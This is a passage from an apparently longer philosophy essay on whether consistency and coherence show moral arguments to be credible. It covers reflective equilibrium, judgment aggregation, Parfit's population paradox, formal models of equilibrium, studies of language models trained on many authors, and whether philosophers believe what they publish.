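4. Therefore well-off people ought to give, and to go on giving until a further gift would cost them something comparable.

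Suppose a nurse and a teacher both read this carefully and agree that the conclusion follows. The nurse finds the principle obvious once she has thought about the pond. She concludes that she has been living wrongly and starts giving away a third of her salary. The teacher cannot believe that he does wrong every time he pays for his daughter's violin lessons, so he concludes that the principle is false. He still thinks he should save the child, but he explains this with a narrower principle that people must rescue anyone in immediate danger in front of them when doing so requires little sacrifice.

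The nurse can ask the teacher to imagine having to rescue a child from the pond every morning for the rest of his life. Each rescue would be a small sacrifice, but together they would take over his mornings. The teacher can accept that burden or say there is a limit to the total sacrifice morality requires. He can also question the third premise, perhaps by arguing that aid often fails to reach the people who need it. None of these responses has to be inconsistent, and neither does the nurse's decision to give.

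Degrees of confidence work the same way. In a valid argument, a reader's doubt about the conclusion should be no greater than the sum of her doubts about the premises. If the nurse has a 1% doubt about the first premise, 10% about the second and 5% about the third, she should be at least 84% confident in the conclusion. The teacher can consistently be only 30% confident in it, but his doubts about the premises must then add up to at least 70%. If he shares the nurse's doubts about the first and third premises, his doubt about the principle must be at least 64%.

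To decide between them, we need some reason to trust one judgment more than another. Berkey (2016), in *The demandingness of morality*, examines the teacher's kind of response, which is common among philosophers who reject otherwise plausible theories for asking too much. He argues that Samuel Scheffler and Richard Miller, two prominent defenders of more moderate views, rely on intuitions that we have strong grounds to think are unreliable. He concludes that moderate principles may demand far more of well-off people than moderates usually accept. If Berkey is right, the teacher should move towards the nurse's position because his intuition about the violin lessons is unreliable, not because he contradicted himself.

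Knight notes that this freedom to revise in either direction is unusual outside moral and political theory. A political theorist may give up a confident moral judgment because it conflicts with an otherwise compelling principle, but it would be improper for an empirical researcher to discard a confident judgment about the facts because it did not fit a favourite hypothesis. Consistency is therefore weaker evidence for the conclusions of a moral essay than for those of a laboratory report, because the essay's author may have reached it by dropping any judgment that conflicted with the argument.

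### Consistency, coherence and like cases

Claims are consistent if they can all be true together. "The river will rise this winter" and "the mayor owns a dog" are consistent, but neither gives any reason to believe the other. Coherence requires the claims to support and explain one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following David Brink, describes the beliefs in a coherent system as having logical, probabilistic and explanatory relations to one another. The flood essay is coherent if, for example, the principle that the city should protect the larger number of homes explains why the city may flood the farms, and the survey of river levels makes it probable that flooding the farms will protect those homes.

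A careful essay usually has this kind of local coherence, since its premises have to be relevant to its conclusion and support it. But an author can also make an essay more coherent by leaving things out. Catherine Elgin, whom the encyclopedia quotes, warns that mutual support "may derive from a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". Knight describes someone who is firmly convinced that the state should protect its citizens from terrorism, and who believes less firmly in a right to privacy, a right to a public trial and a limit on detention before trial. If he reasons only from his firmest conviction, he will arrive at a principle that allows almost any breach of civil rights in the name of public protection. An essay defending that principle could be perfectly coherent, even though the principle conflicts with most of what he believes.

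Firth's consistency condition is different again, because it concerns an observer's reactions to the same act on different occasions. A natural extension would require the observer to react the same way to acts that are alike in every relevant respect. An earlier version of the Stanford entry describes an everyday form of this comparison, in which people compare a judgment about one issue with their beliefs about similar cases.

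Suppose the essayist says that the city may flood the farms because fewer people live there. Then engineers from a downstream port with ten times the city's population propose to flood her street. If she objects, she has reacted differently to what looks like the same kind of act, but her essay contains no contradiction because it never mentions the port. She could also defend herself by pointing to a difference, perhaps that her street has a hospital. Such a difference sometimes matters, but an author may also find one only because she needs it, and this is easier for someone skilled in argument.

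An essay is weak evidence of this kind of consistency because it tests only a few cases. If an author treats one in ten pairs of like cases differently for no good reason, her essay on three randomly chosen pairs has about a 73% chance of containing no such lapse. For a perfectly consistent author, the chance is 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100/73, or about 1.4, so an essay without lapses only slightly raises the probability that its author is consistent. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because authors choose their own examples and can avoid those that would reveal an inconsistency. Even professional philosophers' judgments can vary with the order in which they encounter the cases, and a finished essay would not show this variation.

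### Coherent but monstrous judges

So far the problem has been that an essay shows too little of its author's outlook. Philosophers have also imagined people whose whole outlook is coherent and still appalling. The standard example is an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, from Gibbard's (1999) *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of lectures by the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. This Caligula values torturing people for fun. He makes no factual mistakes, his aims fit together, and he chooses effective means to them, so a critic will find no contradiction in his outlook.

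Firth's consistency condition would not stop this Caligula from counting as an ideal observer, but Firth could exclude him by requiring the observer to have an otherwise ordinary human psychology.

The Caligula example is harder for constructivists. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) describe constructivism's core idea as being that our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true. If Caligula's commitments settle what he has reason to do, and they all favour torture, then he apparently has reason to torture.

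Sharon Street, a constructivist, accepts this result but argues that it is less shocking than it seems. First, hardly anyone could meet the conditions, because a person's beliefs and values would have to fit together perfectly. Second, someone who did meet them would be so unlike any human being that his reasons would seem less counterintuitive if we imagined him in full detail. Third, even if Caligula had a reason to torture, everyone else would still have their reasons to stop him.

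Street defends a milder example in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to Street, discusses a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets having scheduled an agonizing operation for that day. Street points out that his earlier and later selves would in effect be at war. His preferences might be perfectly coherent at each moment, but he is not consistent in Firth's sense, because he reacts to the same operation with indifference on Monday and horror on Tuesday.

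Street also uses such characters against realism. If moral truth does not depend on anyone's values, many different outlooks could be perfectly coherent, yet nearly all mistaken. She compares the realist to someone holding one ticket in an enormous lottery, who should expect to have lost. A realist can reply that we need not think a torturer's outlook is as likely to be correct as a kind person's. That seems right, but the reply relies on a judgment about which outlooks are plausible, and that judgment does not come from coherence.

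Street's strongest point is that complete coherence is rare, so a real person who defends cruelty probably has other values that conflict with it, and critics can appeal to those values. The point is much less reassuring when applied to essays, because an author has to make only a dozen or so claims consistent, and many people can do that while defending a terrible conclusion.

### Kelly and McGrath's objection

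Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) use a similar example against reflective equilibrium. They imagine someone who judges that people are "morally required to occasionally kill randomly". The judgment could meet all of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment. If this person follows the method impeccably and the judgment survives, they end with an unreasonable view. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the method is not correct as it stands.

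They would admit only judgments that are already justified. Knight objects that this would also exclude judgments we want to keep. He is sure that none of his fellow citizens should starve when starvation is avoidable, but he finds it hard to name any evidence for this. He can point out that a starving person will suffer and die, but those facts alone don't establish that anyone ought to prevent it. He would rather admit such judgments and test them against everything else.

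The usual reply to Kelly and McGrath is based on that test and relies on the scrutiny that wide reflective equilibrium requires. Scanlon says the process includes learning more about our considered judgments and perhaps changing them. Knight thinks it extremely likely that so much scrutiny would remove the judgment about random killing. He adds that if the judgment did survive, the method would not have led the man to it, because the man already held it at the start.

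Knight's expectation that scrutiny would remove the judgment is plausible, but he gives no cases in which it did. His other point correctly blames the beliefs the person started with. But an unreasonable belief is no more credible for having been there from the beginning, so the point doesn't help anyone decide how far to trust a view on the grounds that its holder has reached equilibrium.

Knight's better argument compares the method with science. Kelly and McGrath suppose that someone starts with baseless opinions about fruit flies and then studies the insects by the best scientific procedures. They expect the study to correct these opinions and say any that survived would no longer be unreasonable. Knight replaces the vague opinions with the definite beliefs that God created fruit flies by specific acts within the last 10,000 years and that religious duty forbids attending to contrary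 evidence. These beliefs could survive years of careful study and would still be unreasonable. He concludes that neither method guarantees reasonable beliefs, though each makes them more likely than the alternatives do.

On this defence, going through the process is evidence that a view is credible, but does not guarantee it. Some philosophers also require a starting point outside the process. Baumberger and Brun, who develop Elgin's account, hold that a position must be coherent and that enough of the resulting commitments must also have some credibility of their own. The man who favours random killing might fail that requirement, but a critic could show this only by judging the commitment itself.

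### Could one text display the process?

If an argument's justification comes from the process of revision, readers need to see that process as well as the finished argument. Authors sometimes show part of it. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Judith Jarvis Thomson withdrew her earlier view that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. She explained which considerations had changed her mind, so readers can follow how argument led her to give up a judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a later study that reconstructs her paper in terms of reflective equilibrium. Knight also ends his chapter on the method with an extended worked example.

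How much more an author could show depends on what the process includes. Michael DePaul distinguishes a conservative interpretation, in which people revise their judgments only to remove incoherence and give up whatever they were least committed to. Knight reports in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that DePaul says "perhaps a machine" could do the rest once the starting judgments are fixed. On this interpretation, a very long text could set out the starting judgments, the author's degree of commitment to each, and every later step.

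DePaul and Knight prefer a radical interpretation, in which reflection can overturn even a person's strongest commitments, and in which experiences other than argument can properly change her views. Knight's example is a white middle-class man who watches a film about the daily lives of black working-class women and so corrects for the narrowness of his upbringing. Knight also expects people to consider what others believe, including people in other societies, and to ask how their social position has affected their views. An author can report having done these things, but checking her reasoning does not give readers the same experience.

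Suppose the flood essayist wrote that she had opposed the scheme until she spent a month on one of the farms and heard several families say they would rather take compensation and leave. Readers could judge whether that was a good reason to change her mind, but they could not tell from the essay which other families she might have met or whether a second month would have changed her mind back.

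## Reflective equilibrium across a body of moral writing

Essays that are each internally consistent can contradict one another because their authors disagree. The majority views on different questions can also conflict, so a reader who sides with most authors on every question may end up with views that cannot all be true, although no author holds that combination.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three authors write about farming animals. They agree that it is wrong if and only if two claims are true: farming causes animals great suffering, and causing such suffering for food is wrong. Ada accepts both claims and concludes that farming animals is wrong. Ben accepts that farms cause great suffering but thinks that feeding people justifies it. Cora thinks a meal is too trivial to justify great suffering, but she has visited several farms and believes that the animals suffer very little.

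| | Farming causes great suffering | Causing such suffering for food is wrong | Farming animals is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Three people can each write a careful essay on a moral question and still hold inconsistent majority views. Most of them can accept each of two premises and most can reject the conclusion, even though all three agree that the two premises together settle the question. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts where several judges vote.

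Someone who surveys this small literature by counting conclusions will report a two-to-one majority for the view that farming is permissible, while someone who counts support for each premise and then draws the conclusion will report that farming is wrong. Adding more authors would not resolve this disagreement. If 3,000 authors divided equally among the three positions, each premise would have 2,000 supporters, but only 1,000 authors would accept the conclusion that farming is wrong.

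The dilemma can arise whenever three or more claims cannot all be true but would be consistent if any one of them were dropped. The premises of a valid argument and the denial of its conclusion form such a set if the argument has at least two premises and needs them all. Most arguments in moral philosophy meet both conditions.

### List and Pettit's theorem

A cleverer method of counting might seem to be the answer. But Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), proved that no method works in general if it meets a few modest conditions. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent propositions and the conjunction of the two. The method must produce a collective set of judgments that is complete (it takes a side on every proposition), consistent, and deductively closed (it includes whatever follows from it among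 those propositions). The conditions are:

- Universal domain: the method works for every combination of views that people might hold, as long as each person's own views are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which set of views.
- Systematicity: the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on what individuals think of that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

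No method meets all three, as the case of Ada, Ben and Cora shows. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, and a given number must have the same effect on every question. Two of them accept that farming causes great suffering and one denies it, so the method has to favor either the two or the one. If two supporters beat one, the result is the majority row in the table, which is inconsistent. If one supporter beats two, both premises are rejected but farming is judged wrong on Ada's vote alone. That is also inconsistent, because everyone agreed that farming is wrong only if both premises are true.

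People who summarize a literature therefore have to give something up. They could follow a single favourite author, which abandons anonymity. They could leave some questions open, which abandons completeness. Or they could count votes on the premises and derive the conclusion, which abandons systematicity. Although this last method is appealing because premises are supposed to be reasons for the conclusion, it leaves no room for people to reason from conclusions back to premises. The teacher did this when he rejected Singer's principle because he was so sure that violin lessons are permissible.

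The universal domain condition can also be dropped. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that the problem disappears when people's views have a structure he calls unidimensional alignment, meaning that people can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle is in the majority on every proposition, so the majority view is the same as hers and is consistent.

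Ada, Ben and Cora cannot form such a line, because each disagrees with both of the others on one question and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. Writers on income tax might line up fairly well from left to right. Moral philosophers often reach the same conclusion for unrelated reasons, as Ben and Cora do, and then their views are unlikely to line up.

### The mere addition paradox

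Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is an example of the problem from the philosophical literature. It concerns the value of possible populations. In this version, welfare is a number, and any life with welfare above zero is worth living.

| Population | Who lives in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | One million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
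| Mixed | The same million at 100, and another million at 20 | 120 million | 60 |
| Level | Two million people at 70 | 140 million | 70 |

Three comparisons each look plausible:

- Mixed is not worse than Small. The extra people have lives worth living, and their existence harms nobody.
- Level is better than Mixed. It has more welfare in total and on average, and shares it equally.
- Level is worse than Small. Everyone in it is worse off than anyone in Small, and repeating the same steps would eventually favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called that result the Repugnant Conclusion.

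If Small is better than Level and Level is better than Mixed, then Small is better than Mixed, which contradicts the claim that Mixed is not worse than Small. Any two of these three comparisons are consistent with each other.

Each comparison has careful defenders, because the main responses to the paradox each accept a different two of the three. People who rank populations by total welfare accept that Mixed is not worse than Small and that Level is better than Mixed, so they deny that Level is worse than Small. People who rank by average welfare think that Mixed is worse than Small, because the average falls from 100 to 60, and they accept the other two comparisons. Someone who cares most about the best lives can deny that Level is better than Mixed, since moving to Level removes every life at 100. Parfit later explored a view of that kind. If one author defended each position, all three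 comparisons would pass by two votes to one.

Larry Temkin has questioned the assumption that connects the comparisons, namely that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third. He could keep all three judgments by giving up this principle, but most people find it hard to doubt.

A student could read one excellent article in favour of each comparison, believe all three, and make no mistake about any single argument. To find the contradiction, she would have to put the articles side by side, as Parfit did. His work also shows a strength of published philosophy, which is that somebody may eventually notice when separately plausible claims conflict. Philosophers still disagree, however, about which claim to give up.

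### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is supposed to resolve such conflicts through mutual adjustment, but philosophers usually describe the adjustment loosely. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a procedure a computer can carry out.

Their model represents a topic as a fixed pool of sentences, including the negation of each, and the valid arguments that connect them. The agent's commitments are the sentences she currently accepts. She cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may still have implications that contradict each other. Her theory is a set of sentences that serve as principles. It has to be fully consistent, and its content is everything that follows from it.

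The model scores the agent's position in three ways:

- Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. The score falls with each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and with each implication of the theory that the agent does not accept.
- Systematicity measures how much follows from how few principles.
- Faithfulness measures how well the current commitments preserve the ones she started with. Dropping or denying an initial commitment lowers the score, but adding a new one does not.

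A single function combines them:

Overall score = (a × account) + (s × systematicity) + (f × faithfulness).

The weights a, s and f cannot be negative, and they add up to 1. Suppose a moralist can keep her present views, which score 0.9 for account, 0.6 for systematicity and 1 for faithfulness, or move to a tidier position that scores 1, 0.9 and 0.7. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues use in their examples (0.35, 0.55 and 0.1), her present views score 0.745 overall and the tidier position 0.915, so she should move. If faithfulness instead had a weight of 0.8, and the others 0.1 each, her present views would score 0.95 and the tidier position 0.75, so she should keep her present views. Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. In this model, whether he is right depends on the weights, which the method does not fix.

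The agent adjusts her position in two alternating steps. She adopts the theory that scores highest given her current commitments, then adopts the commitments that score highest given that theory. She repeats these steps until neither changes anything. The process always ends, because the score never falls and the number of possible positions is finite. It may end short of the best position overall, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments.

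One example from Beisbart and colleagues has seven sentences. The first implies the third, fourth and fifth, and rules out the sixth. The second implies the fifth, sixth and seventh, and rules out the fourth. An agent first accepts sentences two, three, four and five, without noticing that the second rules out the fourth. In the best position, she gives up the second sentence and adopts the first as her only principle, because it explains the rest of what she believed. They call such a position a full equilibrium, since it has the highest possible score and its theory implies all the agent's commitments and nothing else.

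They also ran 500 simulations with random starting commitments. The process ended at a position with the highest possible score in 95% of them, and 75% of those positions were full equilibria. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. These results come from very small networks of sentences. The model also represents only the narrow form of reflective equilibrium, although background theories can enter it indirectly by adding to the list of valid arguments. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) continues the numerical study of such models.

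### What plays each part in a literature

With the model, we can ask more precisely what a body of moral writing would need to be in reflective equilibrium. Most parts of the model have a rough counterpart in such writing.

| Part of the model | Nearest counterpart in a literature | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of sentences | All the claims that authors have made about the topic | New publications keep adding claims |
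| Valid arguments | Inferences that authors have defended | Authors dispute some of them |
| Commitments | Judgments that most authors accept | Possibly no author holds all of them |
| Theory | A moral theory such as utilitarianism | Several rivals have supporters at once |
| Account | How well a theory handles the usual examples | Authors disagree about the examples |
| Systematicity | The simplicity and scope of a theory | Some authors distrust general theories |
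| Faithfulness | Respect for the judgments from which discussion began | Authors began from different judgments |
| Weights | Each author's sense of which virtues matter most | No common setting |
| Step of revision | A publication that changes or rejects an earlier view | The earlier text remains |

In this model, an inconsistent majority view is an acceptable starting point. The majority on animal farming accepts two premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, but it doesn't accept any sentence along with its negation, so an agent could begin with those commitments and revise them. The discursive dilemma therefore doesn't prevent anyone from reaching equilibrium by reading a literature, but the literature itself has no agent to make the revisions.

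### Can publication take the place of revision?

The best argument for a literature is that many authors together can come closer than one person to the full survey of principles and arguments that wide reflective equilibrium requires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person weighing the principle of utility can consider sheriffs tempted to frame an innocent man, monsters that get more pleasure from resources than anyone else, and machines that simulate a happy life. Each objection has led philosophers to propose new versions of utilitarianism, which attract new objections.

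An author who contributes one good objection improves the collection even if she has never thought about anything else. Suppose a topic has 100 serious principles, and each of 200 authors examines five at random. The chance that nobody examines a particular principle is 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 1 in 28,000. The collection will almost certainly cover all 100, although each author has ignored 95 of them. But if the authors choose only among 20 fashionable principles, nobody will examine the other 80, however many essays they write.

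Different starting points also help. A philosopher who shares all her colleagues' convictions is unlikely to notice what they have taken for granted. Cora may be mistaken in believing that farm animals suffer little, but to answer her essay, Ada has to produce evidence she might otherwise have left out.

But revision requires someone to decide what to give up. Michael DePaul says the inquirer must resolve a conflict by asking what she is most strongly committed to, and T. M. Scanlon calls the search for equilibrium "essentially a first-person enterprise". Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, quotes both as examples of the usual view. When philosophers discover that the three population comparisons conflict, a defender of total welfare gives up one and a defender of average welfare gives up another. Both may have consistent views, but the library still contains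 all three comparisons and the arguments for them.

Old texts make this worse because they remain in print after the writer has changed her mind. Thomson came to reject her earlier view that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley, but students still read the articles that defend it, so anyone who counts texts will find her on both sides.

A defender of the literature can reply that it doesn't have to be in equilibrium itself to help a reader reach one. That seems right, and it makes a broad literature valuable, because it gives the reader many principles and objections to compare. But the conclusion most authors favour might not survive that comparison.

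### Public reflective equilibrium

Some philosophers have proposed versions of reflective equilibrium that involve more than one person. Baderin sorts these proposals by who supplies the principles, who supplies the judgments, and who revises them. On the individual account that Norman Daniels and most others accept, one philosopher does all three.

In Rawls's later work, each person still reaches their own equilibrium, but Rawls looks for agreement among the results. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a religious believer could each reach equilibrium by a different route and still affirm the same political principles. Rawls called an equilibrium "full" when it was wide and everyone affirmed the same conception in it; the formal model uses the word differently. Daniels rejected the suggestion that the method should admit only judgments that most people share, because this would seek consensus too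 early.

Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit involved the public more directly. For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), they interviewed people, including disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response. They drew on the interviewees' theories as well as their judgments. Baderin considers this too ambitious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that many people have no general moral principles or have conflicting ones.

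Baderin prefers to take only judgments about particular cases from the public, and to let the philosopher supply the principles and make the revisions. She prefers this because she thinks philosophers' judgments about cases may already reflect the theories they believe. If so, agreement between a philosopher's judgments and theory is a poor test of the theory.

Treating published essays as a source of considered judgments raises a serious problem, because authors often already have a principle in mind when they choose examples, describe them, and decide which judgments to report. Suppose that 70 of 100 articles report that it is permissible to flood a farm to save a city, and that 50 of those 70 authors reached this judgment because they are utilitarians. A researcher who uses the articles to test utilitarianism will find that it fits most of the judgments, but it helped to produce them.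 In the formal model, utilitarianism would score high on account too easily.

Using the public's judgments avoids some of this circularity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the method loses some of its mutual adjustment when the judgments belong to other people. A philosopher can reject what a farmer says about flooding, but she can't change the farmer's mind for him. Readers of a library can likewise reject what its authors say but can't change their minds for them. A philosopher does the revising in every version Baderin describes, though Wolff and de-Shalit at times describe the public as partners in it. None of these versions treats a collection of opinions as an equilibrium until somebody has revised it.

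### More than one equilibrium

Even if every author completed the process, they might reach different equilibria. Rawls accepted that one person might have no unique equilibrium, and that her starting judgments or the course of her reflection could affect which one she reached. In the formal model's seven-sentence example, an agent who starts by accepting sentences three to seven can organize her views around the first sentence or the second. The two results score equally well but contradict each other, and a random choice during the process decides which one she reaches.

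Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that people can reach different equilibria even from the same starting point, although conflicting equilibria are often explained by different starting points. They simulated agents who consider one case at a time. When an intuition conflicts with a principle, an agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or change how strictly she applies it.

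A variant of the flood example shows how this leads to disagreement. Suppose cases differ in four features: whether the farmers consented, whether they receive compensation, whether the flooding saves lives, and whether the public voted for it. Two judges begin with the same principle, which permits flooding in any case that matches a standard case on at least three of these features. In their standard case, the farmers consented and receive compensation, and the flooding saves lives, but the public did not vote for it.

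Both judges then meet a case in which the answers are no, yes, yes and yes. Their principle forbids the flooding because the case differs from the standard case in two features. Both feel sure, however, that the flooding is permissible. One judge changes the standard case to no, yes, yes and no, and the other changes it to yes, yes, yes and yes. Each has changed one answer, and both principles now permit the new case. Later they consider a flood that saves no lives, though the farmers consented and there was compensation and a public vote. The judge who stopped requiring consent in the standard case forbids this flood because it differs from her standard case in three features. The other judge permits it.

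Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran simulations with groups of ten agents. They designed the process so that each agent was certain to reach an equilibrium, but the agents in a group rarely all reached the same one. All ten agreed only when they shared a great deal, such as their starting principle, intuitions and ways of handling conflicts. Agreement became more likely when everyone's intuitions clustered around a common necessary condition, though this did not guarantee it. With five features per case there are 128 non-trivial equilibria, so if all were equally likely, two agents would have less than a 1% chance of reaching the same one.

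The model may exaggerate the disagreement because its agents never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it. This simplification ensures that they finish, but it also prevents them from reversing an early decision that set them apart. The agents also do not talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that interaction probably helps explain agreement in real communities.

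Authors read each other's published work, which can lead them to agree by giving them good reasons. They may also agree because they had the same teachers, or because journals in their field reward a certain approach. Agreement in a literature is therefore poor evidence that its authors independently reached the same equilibrium. Disagreement also doesn't show that any of them reasoned badly.

Scanlon partly answers the worry about uniqueness. Suppose we compare the judgments and choices that led two people to different equilibria and find neither set worse. He thinks the two views may then be equally justified, and that saying so is as objective as saying that one is better. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means that a careful text may lead back to one of several conflicting and equally justified positions. Majority voting is not a safe way to combine these positions,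 because Ada, Ben and Cora could all be in reflective equilibrium and still produce the inconsistent majority.

### Language models trained on consistent authors

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment Aggregation, Discursive Dilemma and Reflective Equilibrium*, asked whether something similar happens when a language model learns from many authors. Language models were already known to give contradictory answers. For example, when Betz and Richardson questioned Delphi, a system built to make moral judgments, it answered that it was wrong to hurt a cat so that a dog could survive, wrong to hurt the dog so that the cat could survive, and wrong to let both die. They hypothesized that such contradictions may partly result from pretraining, if a model's confidence in a sentence reflects how often authors present that sentence as true.

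They tested this with simulated authors who ranked 200 imaginary objects, which can be thought of as tennis players ranked by height. Each author held consistent beliefs and wrote short texts in an artificial language in which every sentence states that one player is taller or shorter than another. The texts often included simple inferences, for example that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. The researchers created 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each society produced 101,000 texts, and the researchers trained a separate model from scratch on each society's texts.

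To find out what a model had learned, researchers hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and recorded the probability the model assigned to each. They treated this probability as the model's degree of belief and compared it with the share of authors who held the belief. The two were close when most authors had expressed a view on the pair of players, and further apart when many had not.

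An example with three authors shows how inconsistency can arise. Suppose they rank players from tallest to shortest as Kim, Lee, Mo; Lee, Mo, Kim; and Mo, Kim, Lee. Two of the three hold that Kim is taller than Lee, two that Lee is taller than Mo, and two that Mo is taller than Kim. A model that copied these proportions would give each statement a probability of about 0.67, although the three cannot all be true. Under the rule Betz and Richardson use, the two lowest probabilities in such a set must not add up to more than 1, but here they add up to about 1.33.

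Some models broke this rule in as many as one in five of the sets the researchers sampled. Models tended to break it more often when the authors' combined votes also broke it more often (correlation 0.54). Betz and Richardson infer that the models were inconsistent because they had combined the authors' judgments sentence by sentence. The correlation supports this, but it is moderate, so other features of the training may also have mattered.

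The researchers then tried to remove the inconsistencies. At each of 600 steps, a model generated texts that continued from sentences to which it assigned a high probability, and the researchers trained it on the sentences from the highest-scoring texts. In societies of 15 authors with diverse views, who stated only some of their beliefs explicitly, the share of violations fell from roughly 15% to under 4%. Further training on the authors' original texts brought no comparable improvement.

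Betz and Richardson attribute the improvement to the patterns of inference that the models had learned. A model that starts from two sentences may generate the conclusion that follows from them, even though it had assigned that conclusion a low probability. Training on the conclusion then raises its probability. After many such changes, the probabilities become more consistent with one another and gradually stabilize.

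The researchers compare this to reflective equilibrium on what they call a thin conception, which requires only small local revisions that make the whole more coherent and eventually stop. This omits an important step, in which the agent checks her commitments against a separate theory. The formal model that Betz had helped to develop a year earlier includes this step, and Beisbart and colleagues argue that computer models without it do not capture the core of the method. The artificial language cannot express general principles, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to adopting a principle, finding a counterexample and deciding which to give up.

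In a follow-up study, *Probabilistic Coherence, Logical Consistency, and Bayesian Learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson gave such models new evidence after a period of self-training. Models that continued to train on their own texts adjusted related beliefs in rough agreement with the rules of probability. Models were less able to absorb the evidence and remain coherent when the researchers switched self-training off. Both studies used small models and an artificial language, so they are weak evidence of how consistent today's far larger models are. The 2022 paper also does not settle whether contradictions in models trained on ordinary language come from combining many authors' judgments.

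Self-training shows that a single system can revise judgments that came from many people, which a library can't do. The result need not match what any of those people thought, and it need not be correct. A perfectly consistent ranking of players by height can still rank the shortest player as the tallest, just as a perfectly coherent Caligula can still value torture. The simulated societies in the 2022 study had no true ranking of heights, so the experiment could not show whether the models became more accurate as they became more consistent.

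## Whether published arguments state settled convictions

Moral philosophers may not write only what they believe, as the simulated authors in Betz and Richardson's experiment did. This matters for reflective equilibrium, which in Rawls's version starts from judgments a person holds with confidence. Rawls also requires people to make later revisions "with conviction and confidence" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An article's conclusion is often such a revision, because the author may have reached it only by working through the argument. If she still doubts the conclusion, or never believed it, a reader who takes the article as a report of her considered judgment has misunderstood it.

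### The case for publishing without belief

Plakias, in *Publishing without belief* (2019), asks whether philosophers do anything wrong when they publish work they do not believe. She argues that they do not, in three steps:

1. The practice is not wrong in itself.
2. Its consequences give no compelling reason against it, so philosophers should not forbid it.
3. A rule against it would harm the profession.

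Her abstract also raises the question of whether she believes these arguments herself.

The first step assumes that an author's lack of belief is irrelevant to the merit of her work. If the premises of the flood essay are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, they remain so whatever the essayist thinks about flooding farms. A later defence, *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust* (Plakias 2022), illustrates the third step with an underconfident author, who may have a good argument but not trust herself enough to believe its conclusion. A rule requiring belief would stop her from publishing it but allow a more self-assured colleague to publish a worse one.

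Critics tend to imagine a different person, who is evasive or has something to hide. In *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe*, Sarihan (2022) argues that an author's disbelief is irrelevant only in special cases, when the author can't explain it or when it comes from a general policy, such as withholding belief on every disputed question. More often, the author's doubt rests on a reason about the claim itself. Suppose the flood essayist suspects that the survey of river levels is out of date. If she hides the doubt and the reason for it, her readers lose something they need to judge her argument. Sarihan applies the same point to a compromise by the philosopher Will Fleisher, who would permit publishing without belief only when the author is acting as an advocate for a view.

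This objection is a good one, but the reader needs the essayist's reason, which she can give without revealing her state of mind. She can write that the survey may be out of date and explain why she thinks the argument holds even if it is. An author who conceals a serious objection she knows about has not argued carefully.

None of this shows that authors often disbelieve what they publish. Plakias grants that readers are probably right to assume that philosophers believe the views they defend in print, and denies only that philosophers are obliged to believe them.

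### Barnett's argument from disagreement

Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, gives a reason why a conscientious philosopher might not believe her own conclusions. The argument has two premises:

- Conciliationism: a person must withhold belief in the face of disagreement if certain conditions hold, typically that she has good reason to consider her opponents as trustworthy on the matter as herself.
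- Applicability: many disagreements in philosophy meet these conditions.

It follows that philosophers cannot rationally believe many of their controversial views. To support the second premise, Barnett quotes Hilary Kornblith, who has long defended one side of a dispute about justification. Kornblith says it would be reassuring to think that he had better evidence than his opponents, had thought about the issue for longer or was smarter, but he believes none of this. Thomas Grundmann objects that two philosophers can be equally able in general without being equally reliable on the question that divides them. Barnett replies that general ability is still a fallible sign of reliability on a particular question.

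Barnett assumes both premises without trying to prove them and asks what would be left of philosophy. Philosophers who kept believing their views would be irrational, while those who stopped might defend positions as debaters do, without the positions seeming right to them. Sanford Goldberg had proposed an attitude between the two, called speculation. A philosopher who speculates that a view is true thinks it more likely than not, but thinks the evidence is too weak to justify belief.

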